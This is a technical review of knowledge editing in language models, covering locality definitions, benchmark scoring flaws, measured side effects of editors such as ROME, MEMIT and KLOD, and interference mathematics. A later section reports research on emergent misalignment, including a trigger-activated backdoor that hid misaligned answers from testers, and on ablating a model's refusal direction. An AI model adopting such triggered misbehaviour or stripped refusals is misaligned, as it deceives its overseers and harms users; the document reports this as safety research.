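# Provable locality bounds for edits to learned models

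## What is an edit, and when is it local?

Model editing, or knowledge editing, is the practice of changing one fact or behaviour of a trained neural network without retraining it. Most of the work concerns large language models, which continue a text by predicting its next word or word fragment. Some of the facts these models learn from their training text are wrong and others go out of date, but retraining a large model to fix one of them is rarely worth the cost. An edit should make the single correction and leave the model's other behaviour unchanged. This second requirement is called locality, and researchers nearly always check it by testing a sample of unrelated questions. A proof of locality would be much stronger evidence, because it would also limit the damage on questions nobody has tested.

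### Edits and their scope

A trained model is a function f that turns an input x, such as a question, into an output f(x). The model's weights θ, a long list of numbers, determine f. For a language model, the output is a probability for every token (a word or a fragment of one) that could come next. An edit replaces f with a new function f′. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes an editor as a procedure that takes a question, the desired answer and the old weights, and returns new weights. *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (Mazzia, Pedrani and colleagues, 2023) defines an editor more widely, as a map from one function to another, without specifying how the new function is produced. The wider definition is more useful because several editors leave the old weights unchanged and attach a new component to the model.

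In a standard example, a model trained in 2019 may give "Theresa May" a higher probability than "Boris Johnson" as the answer to "Who is the prime minister of the UK?", and someone wants to correct it. After the edit, the model should also give the new answer to "Who is the UK PM?", but its answer to "What sports team does Messi play for?" should not change.

In a follow-up paper, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, give the name "scope" to the set of inputs whose true answer the edit affects. Scope reaches beyond rewordings. "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?" lies inside it, and so does "True or false: Theresa May is the UK PM", though the right answer to neither is "Boris Johnson". The inputs whose output should stay as it was are the protected inputs, and any change of output on one of them is a side effect. A perfect edit would satisfy

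f′(x) = the corrected answer to x, for every x in the edit scope

f′(x) = f(x), for every protected input x.

*Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) has almost the same pair of equations, but the right-hand side of its first equation is the edited answer itself. That equation covers the rewordings but not the true-or-false question.

The border between the two sets is harder to draw than it looks in the equations. "Who was the UK prime minister in 2018?" shares most of its words with the edited question, yet its answer should remain Theresa May. An editor can easily get this case wrong, but the correct answer is clear. "Is the UK prime minister popular?" is harder to classify. The old answer was presumably about May, the edit supplies no information about Johnson's popularity, and it is unclear whether the output should change. Mitchell and colleagues concede that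 the correct scope may be unknown or ambiguous. In practice they define it by example, with one procedure that produces in-scope inputs and another that produces out-of-scope ones. Any proof of locality depends on a similar decision, because it covers only the inputs that someone chose to include in the protected set.

### Keys, values and four families of editor

Many editors act on the feed-forward blocks of a transformer, the standard architecture for language models. A transformer carries a vector (a list of numbers) for each token through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step moves information between tokens, and then a feed-forward block processes each token's vector separately. The block multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function σ to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

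Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, read this arithmetic as a lookup:

FF(x) = σ(x·Kᵀ)·V

Each row of K is a key that responds to some pattern in the text, and the matching row of V is the value that the block adds in proportion to the response. Annotators inspected the text passages that most strongly activated each of 160 keys sampled from a 16-layer model, and found at least one recognisable pattern for every key. But a typical passage activated many keys at once, between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 in a layer.

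Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, shift the vocabulary. For them the key is the whole vector k that enters the second matrix, W, and the value is the whole vector Wk that comes out. Editors that rewrite W use the words in this sense. In the prime-minister case, k would be the vector that arises at the last token of "the UK". The edit has to make W return a value for it from which the later layers produce "Boris Johnson". (Attention has its own "keys" and "values", which are something else.)

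Editors fall into four families, roughly along the lines that Yao and colleagues draw:

- Closed-form weight edits choose a key and a desired value and then solve an equation for the new matrix. ROME, the method of Meng and colleagues, is the best-known case.
- Learned editors are small auxiliary networks that output a weight change. MEND, from the 2021 paper by Mitchell and colleagues, starts from the change that one ordinary training step would make and transforms it into a more targeted one.
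- Added modules leave the old weights in place and insert new neurons that respond to the edited input. An example is the "jet-pack" block of Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Stealth edits to large language models*.
- External memories store the edits outside the model. In SERAC, the system of the 2022 paper, a classifier checks whether a new question falls within the scope of a stored edit, and if none applies the original model's output goes through untouched.

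The usual baseline is fine-tuning, which means further ordinary training on the corrections alone. It has a poor reputation for locality. In *KLOD*, Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026) try to make it more local with a training objective that penalises drift in the rest of the output.

### What benchmarks measure

Benchmarks score three properties. Write top f(x) for the model's most probable answer, xₑ for the edited question and yₑ for the new answer. Then

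reliability = the share of edits with top f′(xₑ) = yₑ

generality = the share of rewordings x of xₑ with top f′(x) = yₑ

locality = the share of sampled unrelated inputs x with top f′(x) = top f(x).

Some papers use "specificity" for the last of these. The MEND paper measures it differently, as the average over unrelated inputs of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old probabilities p and the new ones p′:

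KL(p ‖ p′) = Σ p(y) · log( p(y) / p′(y) ), summed over all possible outputs y.

The KL divergence between a model's output distributions before and after an edit is zero when the two are identical and grows as they become more different. *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation* (2025) measures locality by counting unchanged outputs, while *Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing* (2026), which concerns models that take both images and text, uses KL divergence.

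The two measures can disagree badly. Take a question with two possible answers. If the probabilities move from 51% and 49% to 49% and 51%, the top answer flips, but the KL divergence is only 0.0008 (with natural logarithms). If they move from 99% and 1% to 51% and 49%, the top answer stays the same, but the divergence is 0.62, several hundred times as large. The flip matters to someone who reads only the model's first choice, but the second change matters much more to someone who samples many answers or uses the probabilities as a measure of confidence.

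Another common test is more lenient. In CounterFact, Meng and colleagues' benchmark, the locality test takes subjects that share the edited subject's old answer and checks only that this answer still has a higher probability than the newly inserted one. If the old answer falls from 60% to 2% while the inserted one stays at 1%, the model passes even though it has almost lost the fact. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, found this insensitivity in practice. When they weakened an editor's protective penalty ten-thousandfold, the lenient score fell only from 89.7% to 87.1%, while agreement on the most probable next token fell from 95.4% to 74.1%. They propose to define locality as a distance d(f(x), f′(x)) between the outputs before and after the edit, with no reference to a correct answer. That seems right, at least for protected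 inputs, because an edit that accidentally corrects an unrelated mistake has still had a side effect.

The choice of test questions matters as much as the choice of distance. Meng and colleagues point out that zsRE, another standard benchmark, draws its unrelated facts from a very large pool, whereas edits tend to damage facts about neighbouring subjects. An editor can therefore score well on zsRE despite such damage, because few of the questions test neighbouring subjects.

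### From a score to a guarantee

Mazzia and colleagues define locality as a property of all inputs in a protected set but measure it as lost accuracy on a finite test set. Most of the field does the same. The measured number is a locality score. A locality guarantee is a proved limit on side effects, and a full statement of one must specify the inputs it covers, the distance d it limits, and how strong the limit is. Let ε be the largest acceptable change. Guarantees in the literature come in four strengths.

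*Exact on a finite list.* For given inputs x₁, …, xₙ,

d(f(xᵢ), f′(xᵢ)) ≤ ε for every i from 1 to n.

If a model always gives the same output for the same input, a clean test run already provides this kind of guarantee for the tested inputs. *BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) records such guarantees in certificates. The method compares blocks of a language model with replacement blocks on recorded prompts, reports the largest error, and attaches cryptographic fingerprints of the files so that others can repeat the calculation. Andric describes the certificates as "data-restricted evidence" and makes no claims about future inputs.

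*On average over a distribution.* For inputs x drawn from a distribution D,

E[ d(f(x), f′(x)) ] ≤ ε.

A benchmark's locality score estimates an average like this one from a sample. It becomes a guarantee only with a statistical argument. For instance, if the edit changes no answers on 1,000 independent draws from D, the true rate of change under D is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. The argument fails if users' questions come from a different distribution.

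*With high probability.* For x drawn from D and a small number δ,

Pr[ d(f(x), f′(x)) ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ.

Sutton and colleagues prove a theorem of this form. Their edit contains a detector that should respond only to the edited prompt, and they show that a prompt from D sets it off with probability at most 2^(−(1+n)/2). The number n is the "intrinsic dimension" of the model's internal vectors, a measure of how reliably a simple linear test tells two random prompts apart. With n = 19, the bound is 2^(−10), about one in a thousand. When the detector stays off, a jet-pack block passes its input along unchanged, so the bound on false alarms is also a bound on side effects, with ε = 0. The same does not quite hold for an edit written into an existing layer, because it has to overwrite a neuron.

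*For every input in a region.* For a set R,

d(f(x), f′(x)) ≤ ε for all x in R.

R may contain infinitely many inputs, such as all points of a box in the space of vectors that represent the text. Nobody can check them one at a time, so a proof has to rely on properties of the function itself. In *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026) do this for small networks. Their certificates guarantee that an edit preserves decisions. An output that was positive throughout R must stay positive, though its size may change. In the formula, d is 0 if the decision stays the same and 1 if it flips.

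A guarantee over a region implies the other three for any list or distribution inside that region. The reverse requires a further assumption, such as a limit on how quickly f and f′ can vary between nearby inputs.

Suppose there are a million protected questions and the prime-minister edit makes the model answer a thousand of them wrongly. One of these is "Who was the UK prime minister in 2018?", to which the model now replies "Boris Johnson". The other 999,000 answers, or 99.9%, are unchanged, so if D picks questions uniformly, the model satisfies a high-probability guarantee with δ = 0.001. Yet anyone who asks the 2018 question gets the wrong answer every time, and anyone who wants a wrong answer can find one of the thousand questions and keep asking it. A benchmark of 1,000 random questions has a 0.999^1000 chance, about 37%, of including none of the wrongly answered ones, in which case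 the measured locality is 100%.

More test questions would shrink that 37% quickly, but they would not help against a rare enough fault. Uddin and colleagues built a tiny network and an edit meant to remove one of its skills. The edit passed at all 40,401 points of a test grid, but a solver then found that the skill was still intact at an input between those points.

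## What side effects have been measured?

Testers have to guess where an edit might have side effects. CounterFact tests for them in neighbouring subjects, and the best editors of 2022 scored within a few points of the unedited model on its questions. Later researchers tested the same editors with different questions, scoring or numbers of edits and found much more damage.

### Single edits

Suppose a model is edited to say that the native language of the French actress Danielle Darrieux is English. CounterFact then has the model complete "The native language of Montesquieu is", where the right answer is still French. In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) introduced CounterFact+, which puts the sentence "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English." before the same prompt. In both tests, the model passes if it gives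 "French" a higher probability than "English". The researchers ran both tests on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, making one edit at a time with either ROME or MEMIT, which extends ROME by spreading the weight change over several layers.

| GPT-J | Passes, CounterFact | Passes, CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 83% | 63% |
| Fine-tuning of one layer | 79% | 54% |
| ROME | 79% | 33% |
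| MEMIT | 82% | 40% |

The extra sentence lowers even the unedited model's score by 20 points, probably because language models tend to repeat text from their prompt. Edited models should therefore be compared with the unedited model on the same test. Measured this way, ROME lowers the score by 4 points on the original questions and 30 on those with the extra sentence. On the smaller GPT-2 XL, the drops are 2 and 38 points. Fine-tuning does the least harm on CounterFact+, though it generalizes less well to rewordings of the edited fact.

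A prompt that repeats the false statement resembles ordinary use, because people who use an edited model will often mention the edited subject before asking about something else. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues give the example of a small GPT-2 model edited to place the Louvre in Rome. After a mention of the Louvre, the model also completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome".

A much rarer failure ruins the whole model. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, searched for it with a standard measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text:

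perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p(tokenᵢ | the tokens before it) )

In one experiment, CounterFact edits were applied one at a time to fresh copies of three models, and any perplexity above 1,000 was counted as a collapse. A perplexity of 50 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. Single ROME edits caused 77 collapses in GPT-2 XL, 85 in GPT-J and 21 in Llama2-7b, which is fewer than one edit in a hundred for each model. In the worst case, GPT-J's perplexity rose from 50 to 184,391, and its accuracy on PIQA, a two-choice test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 75% to 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Most of the harmful edits to the two GPT models had a single common word, such as "Canada" or "Minecraft", as their subject, at the start of the prompt.

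The usual locality score did not help identify collapsed models. One ROME edit changed the maker of a product called Motion from Apple to Microsoft. It raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity from 68 to 6,275, yet the locality score was a perfect 1. Another edit changed Vanderbilt University's location from Nashville to Toronto and scored 0, although perplexity stayed at 68. Yang and colleagues attribute the problem to the small number of test questions and the simplicity of the task, which only requires the model to complete a phrase. Averaging the scores makes collapses even harder to detect, because a few collapsed models among thousands of healthy ones barely change the mean.

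In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) found the same kind of edit and called it a "disabling edit". Disabling edits moved the edited layer's weights about 400 times as far as ordinary edits did. The cause was largely ROME's code, which computed the edited key inconsistently. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) switched to a corrected version called R-ROME and reported only minor side effects from single edits. Collapse after one edit is therefore no longer a fair criticism of the method, though it remains a good example of severe damage that a locality score did not reflect.

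### Many edits to one model

Gupta and colleagues applied sequences of 1,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, testing the models along the way. With ROME, nearly every new edit succeeded at first. Meanwhile, scores on neighbouring facts declined steadily, and some earlier edits stopped working. No two edits in a sequence shared a subject, so the loss of an earlier edit was a side effect of later ones. The models also got gradually worse at four language tasks, including judging whether a film review is positive.

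Then, somewhere between 100 and 1,000 edits depending on the sequence, a single edit broke the model. It lost almost all the earlier edits, failed the language tasks and no longer responded to new edits. The model edited with MEMIT lasted until about 1,400 edits and forgot roughly a third as many facts along the way. When Gupta and colleagues took the edit that had broken the MEMIT model and applied it first to a fresh copy, it had little effect, so the damage from MEMIT must have built up over the whole sequence.

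Some sequences of edits do no visible harm. In the 2024 study by Yang and colleagues, Llama2-7b's accuracy on PIQA was 78% both before and after 107 consecutive ordinary ROME edits. The same edits reduced it to 52% when made with MEND and to 58% when made with fine-tuning. But ROME's result came from a short sequence of edits that had each already passed the perplexity test on its own.

The 2025 study by Yang and colleagues applied 1,000 edits in a row and marked answers more strictly than most earlier evaluations. Those evaluations used teacher forcing, in which the tester gives the model the correct answer up to each token and checks only the next one, so a mistake cannot affect the rest of the answer. Testers also cut the output off at the length of the correct answer, so nothing the model added afterwards counted against it. One edited model, asked about the end of April Fools' Day, produced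 the expected "April 1st" and then continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". The earlier method would mark this answer correct. Yang and colleagues also found two smaller problems. Testers used the same bare prompt for the edit and the test, and they gave credit for partly correct answers.

A newer evaluation lets the model write its whole answer and has another language model judge it. By this measure, single edits corrected only 38.5% of the questions that Llama-2-7b-chat had originally got wrong, averaged over six editors. Earlier papers had reported success rates of about 96%. The old scoring also overstates locality. After 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8b with WISE, an editor that writes its changes to a separate memory module, locality was 74% by the old scoring and 10% by the new.

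Across three models, the average locality after 1,000 edits was 21.3%, but GRACE raised that average considerably. GRACE, which stores its edits outside the original weights, scored 100% on every model, while the remaining combinations of editor and model averaged only about 4%. However, GRACE's edits produced a correct answer in only about 2% of cases, and high locality is easy to achieve when an editor rarely changes any answers.

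More recent methods have improved on these results. Jeong and colleagues compared eight methods, including their own KLOD, after 3,000 edits. The table gives some of their results for Llama3-8B-Instruct on CounterFact. General ability is the average over five tests that include mathematics, general knowledge and translation. AlphaEdit is a null-space method: it projects each weight change so that the change has no effect on a stored sample of other knowledge. UltraEdit and LocFT-BF are two other recent editors, and LocFT-BF is based on fine-tuning.

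| Method | Edit success | Locality | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.9% | 100% | 62.1 |
| ROME | 15.4% | 1.0% | 17.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 80.3% | 15.8% | 25.5 |
| UltraEdit | 35.9% | 6.4% | 60.8 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.8% | 1.9% | 41.9 |
| KLOD | 99.7% | 44.8% | 60.8 |

KLOD does best by a wide margin, but it still changed more than half of the unrelated predictions. Its edits also carried over to rewordings only 47% of the time, compared with 56% for LocFT-BF. UltraEdit changed 94% of the unrelated predictions, even though general ability fell by little more than one point. A model can evidently keep its skill at arithmetic and translation while losing individual facts.

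Measured locality depends about as much on the benchmark as on the method. On zsRE, KLOD's locality after 3,000 edits was 86% and LocFT-BF's was 51%. The gap between zsRE and CounterFact results may come partly from the edits, because CounterFact inserts false statements that are harder to edit into the model, and probably comes partly from zsRE's more distant test questions.

In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) examined whether editing weights is worthwhile. They compared the main weight editors with SCR, a retrieval method that stores new facts as text and adds the relevant ones to the prompt for each question. SCR beat every weight editor on every model they tried. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of Llama trained for step-by-step reasoning, SCR gave the new answer to 90% of edited questions after a sequence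 of edits, compared with 46% for AlphaEdit and 1% for ROME.

Their locality figures apparently count correct answers. The paper's formula compares each model with its unedited self, so the unedited model should score 100%, but it scores only 15.5%. That is therefore the most that an editor could be expected to preserve. SCR and GRACE both kept the full 15.5%, while AlphaEdit fell to 8.0% and ROME and MEND fell to zero. The unedited model answers the other 84.5% of the questions incorrectly, and an edit could change every one of those answers to a different wrong answer without affecting the score.

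Ren and colleagues also tested mathematical reasoning. After 100 edits, accuracy was close to zero with ROME, but with AlphaEdit it stayed near the unedited model's and was sometimes slightly higher. AlphaEdit's halved locality would thus have gone unnoticed in a test of reasoning alone, much like UltraEdit's. In Jeong and colleagues' experiment, the model edited with AlphaEdit did lose most of its general ability, but they made 3,000 edits and used a different model and different tests.

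Retrieval slows down every answer because it requires looking up facts and reading a longer prompt. Ren and colleagues say their results should not be taken as a reason to reject weight editing entirely, since it might still work under careful constraints. They also give a theorem about why local weight changes spread, but the experimental comparison does not depend on it.

### Which facts suffer

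A large language model contains too many facts for anyone to check them all after an edit. Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, therefore built a network of invented facts small enough to test thoroughly. It linked 200 entities through 50 relations. They trained small models with the GPT-2 architecture until the models reproduced about 99% of the facts, then made ROME edits and checked which facts the models still reproduced.

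Facts with the same relation but a different subject survived at least 99% of the time. Other facts about the edited subject survived only 17% to 57% of the time, depending on the network and the depth of the model, and in five of the six models more than half were lost. If the same pattern holds in large models, editing the UK's prime minister is more likely to damage facts about the UK's capital or currency than the fact of who is prime minister of Canada.

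CounterFact's locality questions all concern other subjects with the same relation. In the artificial world, such questions would have revealed almost no damage. CounterFact's lenient scoring rule, which only requires the original answer to remain more probable than the inserted one, would have hidden still more. In one 12-layer model, 82% of the facts about the edited subject met this requirement, but the original answer remained the model's top answer for only 25%.

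The artificial facts have no logical connection to one another, so any change to a fact other than the edited one is a side effect. When a real fact is edited, some other facts about the same subject should change too, and ripple benchmarks test whether they do.

Takahashi and colleagues also looked for properties that make some facts more harmful to edit than others. They compared a network whose links were spread fairly evenly with one that had a few highly connected hubs, which is closer to the structure of real knowledge. In the network with hubs, edits to well-connected subjects did far more harm. The rank correlation between a subject's number of connections and the total loss of accuracy was between 0.82 and 0.94, compared with about 0.3 in the even network. Some of this correlation is probably due to the number of facts about each subject. If an edit mainly damages facts about its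 own subject, the total loss will be larger for a subject with more facts, even if each fact is at no greater risk.

Among the facts about an edited subject, the ones that changed tended to involve relations similar to the edited relation, as measured by the model's internal vectors. This was true in all six models, and it is useful because a tester can compute the similarity before making the edit. A second finding is weaker than it looks. Damaged facts scored higher on what Takahashi and colleagues call distortion, defined as

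‖change in the vector for subject and relation‖ / ‖change in the vector for the subject alone‖.

For any given edit, this fraction has the same denominator for every fact about the subject, so the comparison shows little more than that the facts whose vectors moved furthest were the ones whose answers changed. The comparison also requires the edited model, so it cannot be used to predict side effects before an edit is made. The setting is also far from a real language model, since every name is a single token and every sentence has three tokens.

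Side effects can also be measured without writing new test questions. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Edits*, object that existing benchmarks use a finite set of handmade prompts and so cover only a narrow part of what the model knows. They add random noise to the embeddings of a CounterFact prompt, which are the vectors a language model converts tokens into before processing them. They then run the result through the model before and after editing and compare the two final internal vectors by cosine similarity, which is 100% if the vectors point in the same direction. They generate 6,000 inputs this way.

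After 1,000 edits to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the average similarity was 52% for ROME and about 83% for both MEMIT and AlphaEdit. On GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit reached only 68%. The paper compares these numbers with success rates above 90% on the usual benchmarks and concludes that those benchmarks may overestimate how robust the editors are. The two kinds of figure are hard to compare, because a similarity of 83% doesn't measure how many answers changed, and a vector with noise added may not correspond to any sentence a user could type. Some of the noisy inputs are also so close to an edited question that they may fall within the edit scope, where the output should change. The criticism of handmade prompts is still right, but 6,000 random points are also a finite sample.

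### Edits that change behaviour

Some edits are meant to remove a behaviour instead of correcting a fact. Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, try to stop a model from reproducing passages of its training text. Their method selects positions in a passage where a small change should have a large effect. It then makes the next word of the passage less likely by adjusting a few of the vectors that feed-forward neurons add to the model's running state. In the main experiment, they edited the open model OLMo-7B separately for each of 634 passages, restoring the original weights each time. Repeated sampling and other ways of generating text still recovered 24% of the passages after five vector updates per passage, and 2% after twenty.

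Three kinds of tests measured side effects, ranging from text closely related to the edit to the model's general performance. The first uses other sentences in which the suppressed word is the right continuation. For example, an edit that makes the model avoid "wife" in a famous opening line may also make it avoid the word in an ordinary sentence that calls for it. The second measures the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after the edit on random text. The third measures how well the edited model predicts Wikipedia articles and performs on three standard tasks.

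The results depended heavily on the distance. With five updates, scores on the standard tasks moved by less than 0.4 points, and changes on random text were also small. But on sentences that needed the suppressed word, the edit damaged 19.3% of the predictions that the original model had got right. Twenty updates raised this to 53.3%. REVS, an earlier method for the same purpose, damaged 4.1%, though it left more passages recoverable on this model. All of these edits would have seemed harmless if only the standard tasks had been run.

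When Hakimi and colleagues let the edits accumulate, results on the broad tests also changed. With up to 50 passages and five updates per passage, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 1.3 from a starting value of 16.6, and no task lost more than 2.2 points. At 100 passages, perplexity rose by an average of 52.9, and accuracy on factual questions dropped by 15.3 points. The same 100 edits raised perplexity by 1.5 in one order and by 107.7 in another. Testing one order therefore gives little information about the others, and there are far too many possible orders to test them all.

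Other ways of changing behaviour show similar trade-offs. As a control, Hakimi and colleagues tried activation steering, which alters a model's internal vectors while it runs, without changing its weights. It suppressed passages about as well as the five-update version of their method, but made the model repeat itself more often. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) measured what else changes when a chat model loses its tendency to refuse harmful requests. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics stayed within the margin of error for most of the models evaluated, but scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell consistently.

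Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, found a side effect where few people would have looked. They fine-tuned GPT-4o only on code, using 6,000 examples in which the assistant writes code with security flaws and does not tell the user. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including the view that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. On a wider set of questions, fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%.

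The control experiments make it less likely that general damage from fine-tuning explains the result. The effect did not appear in a model trained on secure code, or in one trained on the same insecure code when the user in each example had asked for it for a computer security class. The side effect depended on what the examples implied about the assistant, which a locality benchmark built from factual questions cannot test. In a further experiment, a model learned to write insecure code only when a trigger phrase appeared in the prompt. That model gave misaligned answers only when the trigger was present, so a tester who did not know the phrase would not have found the problem.

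Fine-tuning on thousands of examples is a much larger intervention than a ROME edit, but smaller weight changes can evidently also cause broad misalignment. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on narrow sets of bad advice, for example about medicine, and obtained misaligned answers to unrelated questions up to 40% of the time. The effect appeared in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, and even when the whole change was a single rank-one adapter, which adds to a weight matrix the product of one column vector and one row vector. A ROME edit has exactly this form, though ROME computes the vectors differently, and nobody has shown that correcting a fact with it makes a model misaligned.

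Measurements like these can disprove a locality guarantee but not prove one. No one can prove that 1,000 successive MEMIT edits leave unrelated answers unchanged, because almost none of the sampled answers survived in the models that Yang and colleagues tested. Good scores, such as GRACE's, don't bound the side effects on questions outside the sample. Hakimi and colleagues write that their tests "cannot establish that an edit is local in general". Such a bound requires knowing how the edit acts on untested inputs, which depends on what the changed weights do to the vectors passing through them.

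## Why does a small weight change spread?

A ROME edit changes one weight matrix in one layer. But that matrix processes every token of every prompt, so the change also acts on text unrelated to the edited fact. A short formula gives the exact size of the disturbance within the edited layer, but its effect on the model's answer is much harder to calculate because many later layers transform it first.

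### The edit as a least-squares problem

Meng and colleagues treat the edited matrix W as a memory that stores pairs of keys and values. Let the columns of a matrix K be the keys already stored, and the columns of V the matching values. The derivation assumes that training has made W the best fit to these pairs, so that it minimises the total squared error ‖WK − V‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives

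WC = VKᵀ, with C = KKᵀ.

C is the covariance of the keys, computed without subtracting their mean. Nobody has a list of the keys a model stores, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from a sample of Wikipedia text.

The edited matrix Ŵ should fit the old pairs as well as possible while returning exactly the value v for the key k. Adding this constraint, with a vector Λ of Lagrange multipliers, changes the equation to

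ŴC = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ.

Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves (Ŵ − W)C = Λkᵀ, and the requirement Ŵk = v then determines Λ. Write r = v − Wk for the residual, which is the gap between the value the edit needs and the value the old matrix returns. The weight change is

ΔW = r · kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

ROME computes k by averaging the vectors at the subject's last token over 50 short random prefixes. It finds v by gradient descent, searching for a vector that makes the model produce the new answer. A penalty in this search discourages changes to how the model completes "[subject] is a". This penalty is the only part of the method that deals with other facts about the same subject.

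MEMIT handles many facts at once. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, drop the exact constraint and simply add the new pairs to the sum of squared errors. Let K₁ hold the new keys and R their residuals, one column per edit. The same subtraction now gives

ΔW = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, with C₀ = λ · E[kkᵀ],

where the average runs over keys from ordinary text and λ, typically 15,000, sets how much the old keys count against the new ones. For a single edit, this is ROME's weight change multiplied by s/(1 + s), where s = kᵀC₀⁻¹k. So one MEMIT update disturbs other keys less than ROME does, but only because it makes the edit itself less completely, by the same factor.

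MEMIT makes up the shortfall by editing several layers in turn (six in GPT-J). It targets a sixth of the required change at the first layer, a fifth of what remains at the next, and so on. MEMIT is still a standard choice for research on this family of editors, as in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026).

### The interference formula

To find out what a ROME edit does to a protected key k′, multiply the weight change by it:

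ΔW k′ = r · (k′ᵀC⁻¹k) / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

The value for k′ moves along r, the same direction as the edited value, and the fraction is the share of the edited value's change that the value for k′ receives. The fraction measures how much the two keys overlap after a rescaling that makes keys vary equally in every direction. *Knowledge in Superposition* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) derives this formula and extends it to sequences of edits.

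Suppose C is the identity matrix, the UK has the key k = (1, 0) and Canada has the key k′ = (0.6, 0.8). Then k′ᵀk = 0.6 and kᵀk = 1, so an edit to the UK's prime minister also applies 60% of the change to Canada's value. A country with the key (0, 1) would receive none of the change, and one with the key (2, 0) would receive 200% of it.

Other facts about the edited subject are more exposed to the edit. A language model processes text from left to right, so when a prompt begins with the subject, the subject's key doesn't depend on which fact the prompt is about. "The UK has its capital in" and "The UK has as its prime minister" produce the same key at "UK", so the overlap is 1 for any C. Whether the model still gives the same capital after an edit to the prime minister depends on v and on how later layers use it.

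Takahashi and colleagues measured how far ROME's weight change pushed different facts in their artificial worlds. In one six-layer model, the average push was 19.2 for facts that shared the edited subject and 3.8 for facts that shared only the relation. This difference fits the damage they found, but the size of the push cannot fully explain that damage. In their 24-layer model of the network with hubs, the averages were close, at 5.9 and 4.7, yet fewer same-subject facts survived than in any other model, while the same-relation facts were almost untouched.

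ROME does have one useful guarantee. Because W was already the best fit, the squared error of the new matrix is the old error plus ‖ΔW K‖², the total squared movement of the stored values. ROME therefore makes this movement as small as any exact edit of W can. The minimum is

‖r‖² / (kᵀC⁻¹k),

which is above zero whenever C has an inverse. If the edited key is typical of the sample and keys have D entries, the average squared movement is ‖r‖²/D. That is a locality guarantee on average over a distribution, but only for the output of one matrix and only on keys like those in the Wikipedia sample.

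With D = 4,096, the typical movement is 1/√4096 = 1/64 of the length of r, or about 1.6%. Random unit keys in 4,096 dimensions have the same typical overlap when C is the identity. A single edit then does little to an average key. After 10,000 edits of equal size with independent signs, the movements partly cancel, and their sum grows with the square root of the number of edits:

√10,000 × 1/64 ≈ 1.6.

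The protected value has moved by about 1.6 times the size of one edit, although nobody edited it. If all the signs agreed, it would have moved by 10,000/64, or about 156, times that size. Hu and colleagues write that interference accumulates linearly, which matches the second case.

Real edits probably fall between the two. *Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing* compared successive edits to models that take images and text. Early edits changed a varied set of weights, but later ones kept changing the same small set, and even edits far apart in the sequence remained correlated. Assuming independent signs is therefore optimistic. The formula also applies when k′ is the key of an earlier edit, so every new edit disturbs the ones before it. This would explain why models forget some earlier edits during a long sequence.

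### Why the overlaps cannot all vanish

Interference would disappear if each fact's key were at right angles to every other key. But a space with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 such directions, and a large language model appears to store far more facts than that. Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions, using directions that are only nearly at right angles.

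There is a limit to how small the overlaps can be. For n keys of length 1 in d dimensions, the squared overlaps over all pairs, including each key with itself, add up to at least n²/d. On average, then, the squares of one key's overlaps with all the others add up to at least n/d − 1. *TANSAR* (2026) applies this to a simple memory that stores each pair as a product of key and value and adds the products together. Crosstalk is the error that the other pairs add when someone looks up a key. If the values are at right angles and have length 1, the mean squared crosstalk can be ε² or less only if

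n ≤ d(1 + ε²).

With 8,192 facts in 4,096 dimensions, the error is on average at least as large as the value itself. The memory may still give the right answers. If it returns whichever stored value is closest to the noisy result, most of the noise makes no difference, and *TANSAR* quotes a nominal capacity of about 250,000 random pairs for d = 2,048. A badly disturbed vector doesn't always mean a wrong answer. (*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) nevertheless claims an impossibility theorem for editing on the basis of superposition.)

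Hu and colleagues calculated the overlap between the keys of every pair of 128 CounterFact subjects, in each layer of eleven models with up to 13 billion parameters. Every layer of every model had nonzero overlaps. Most were small, but a few were very large.

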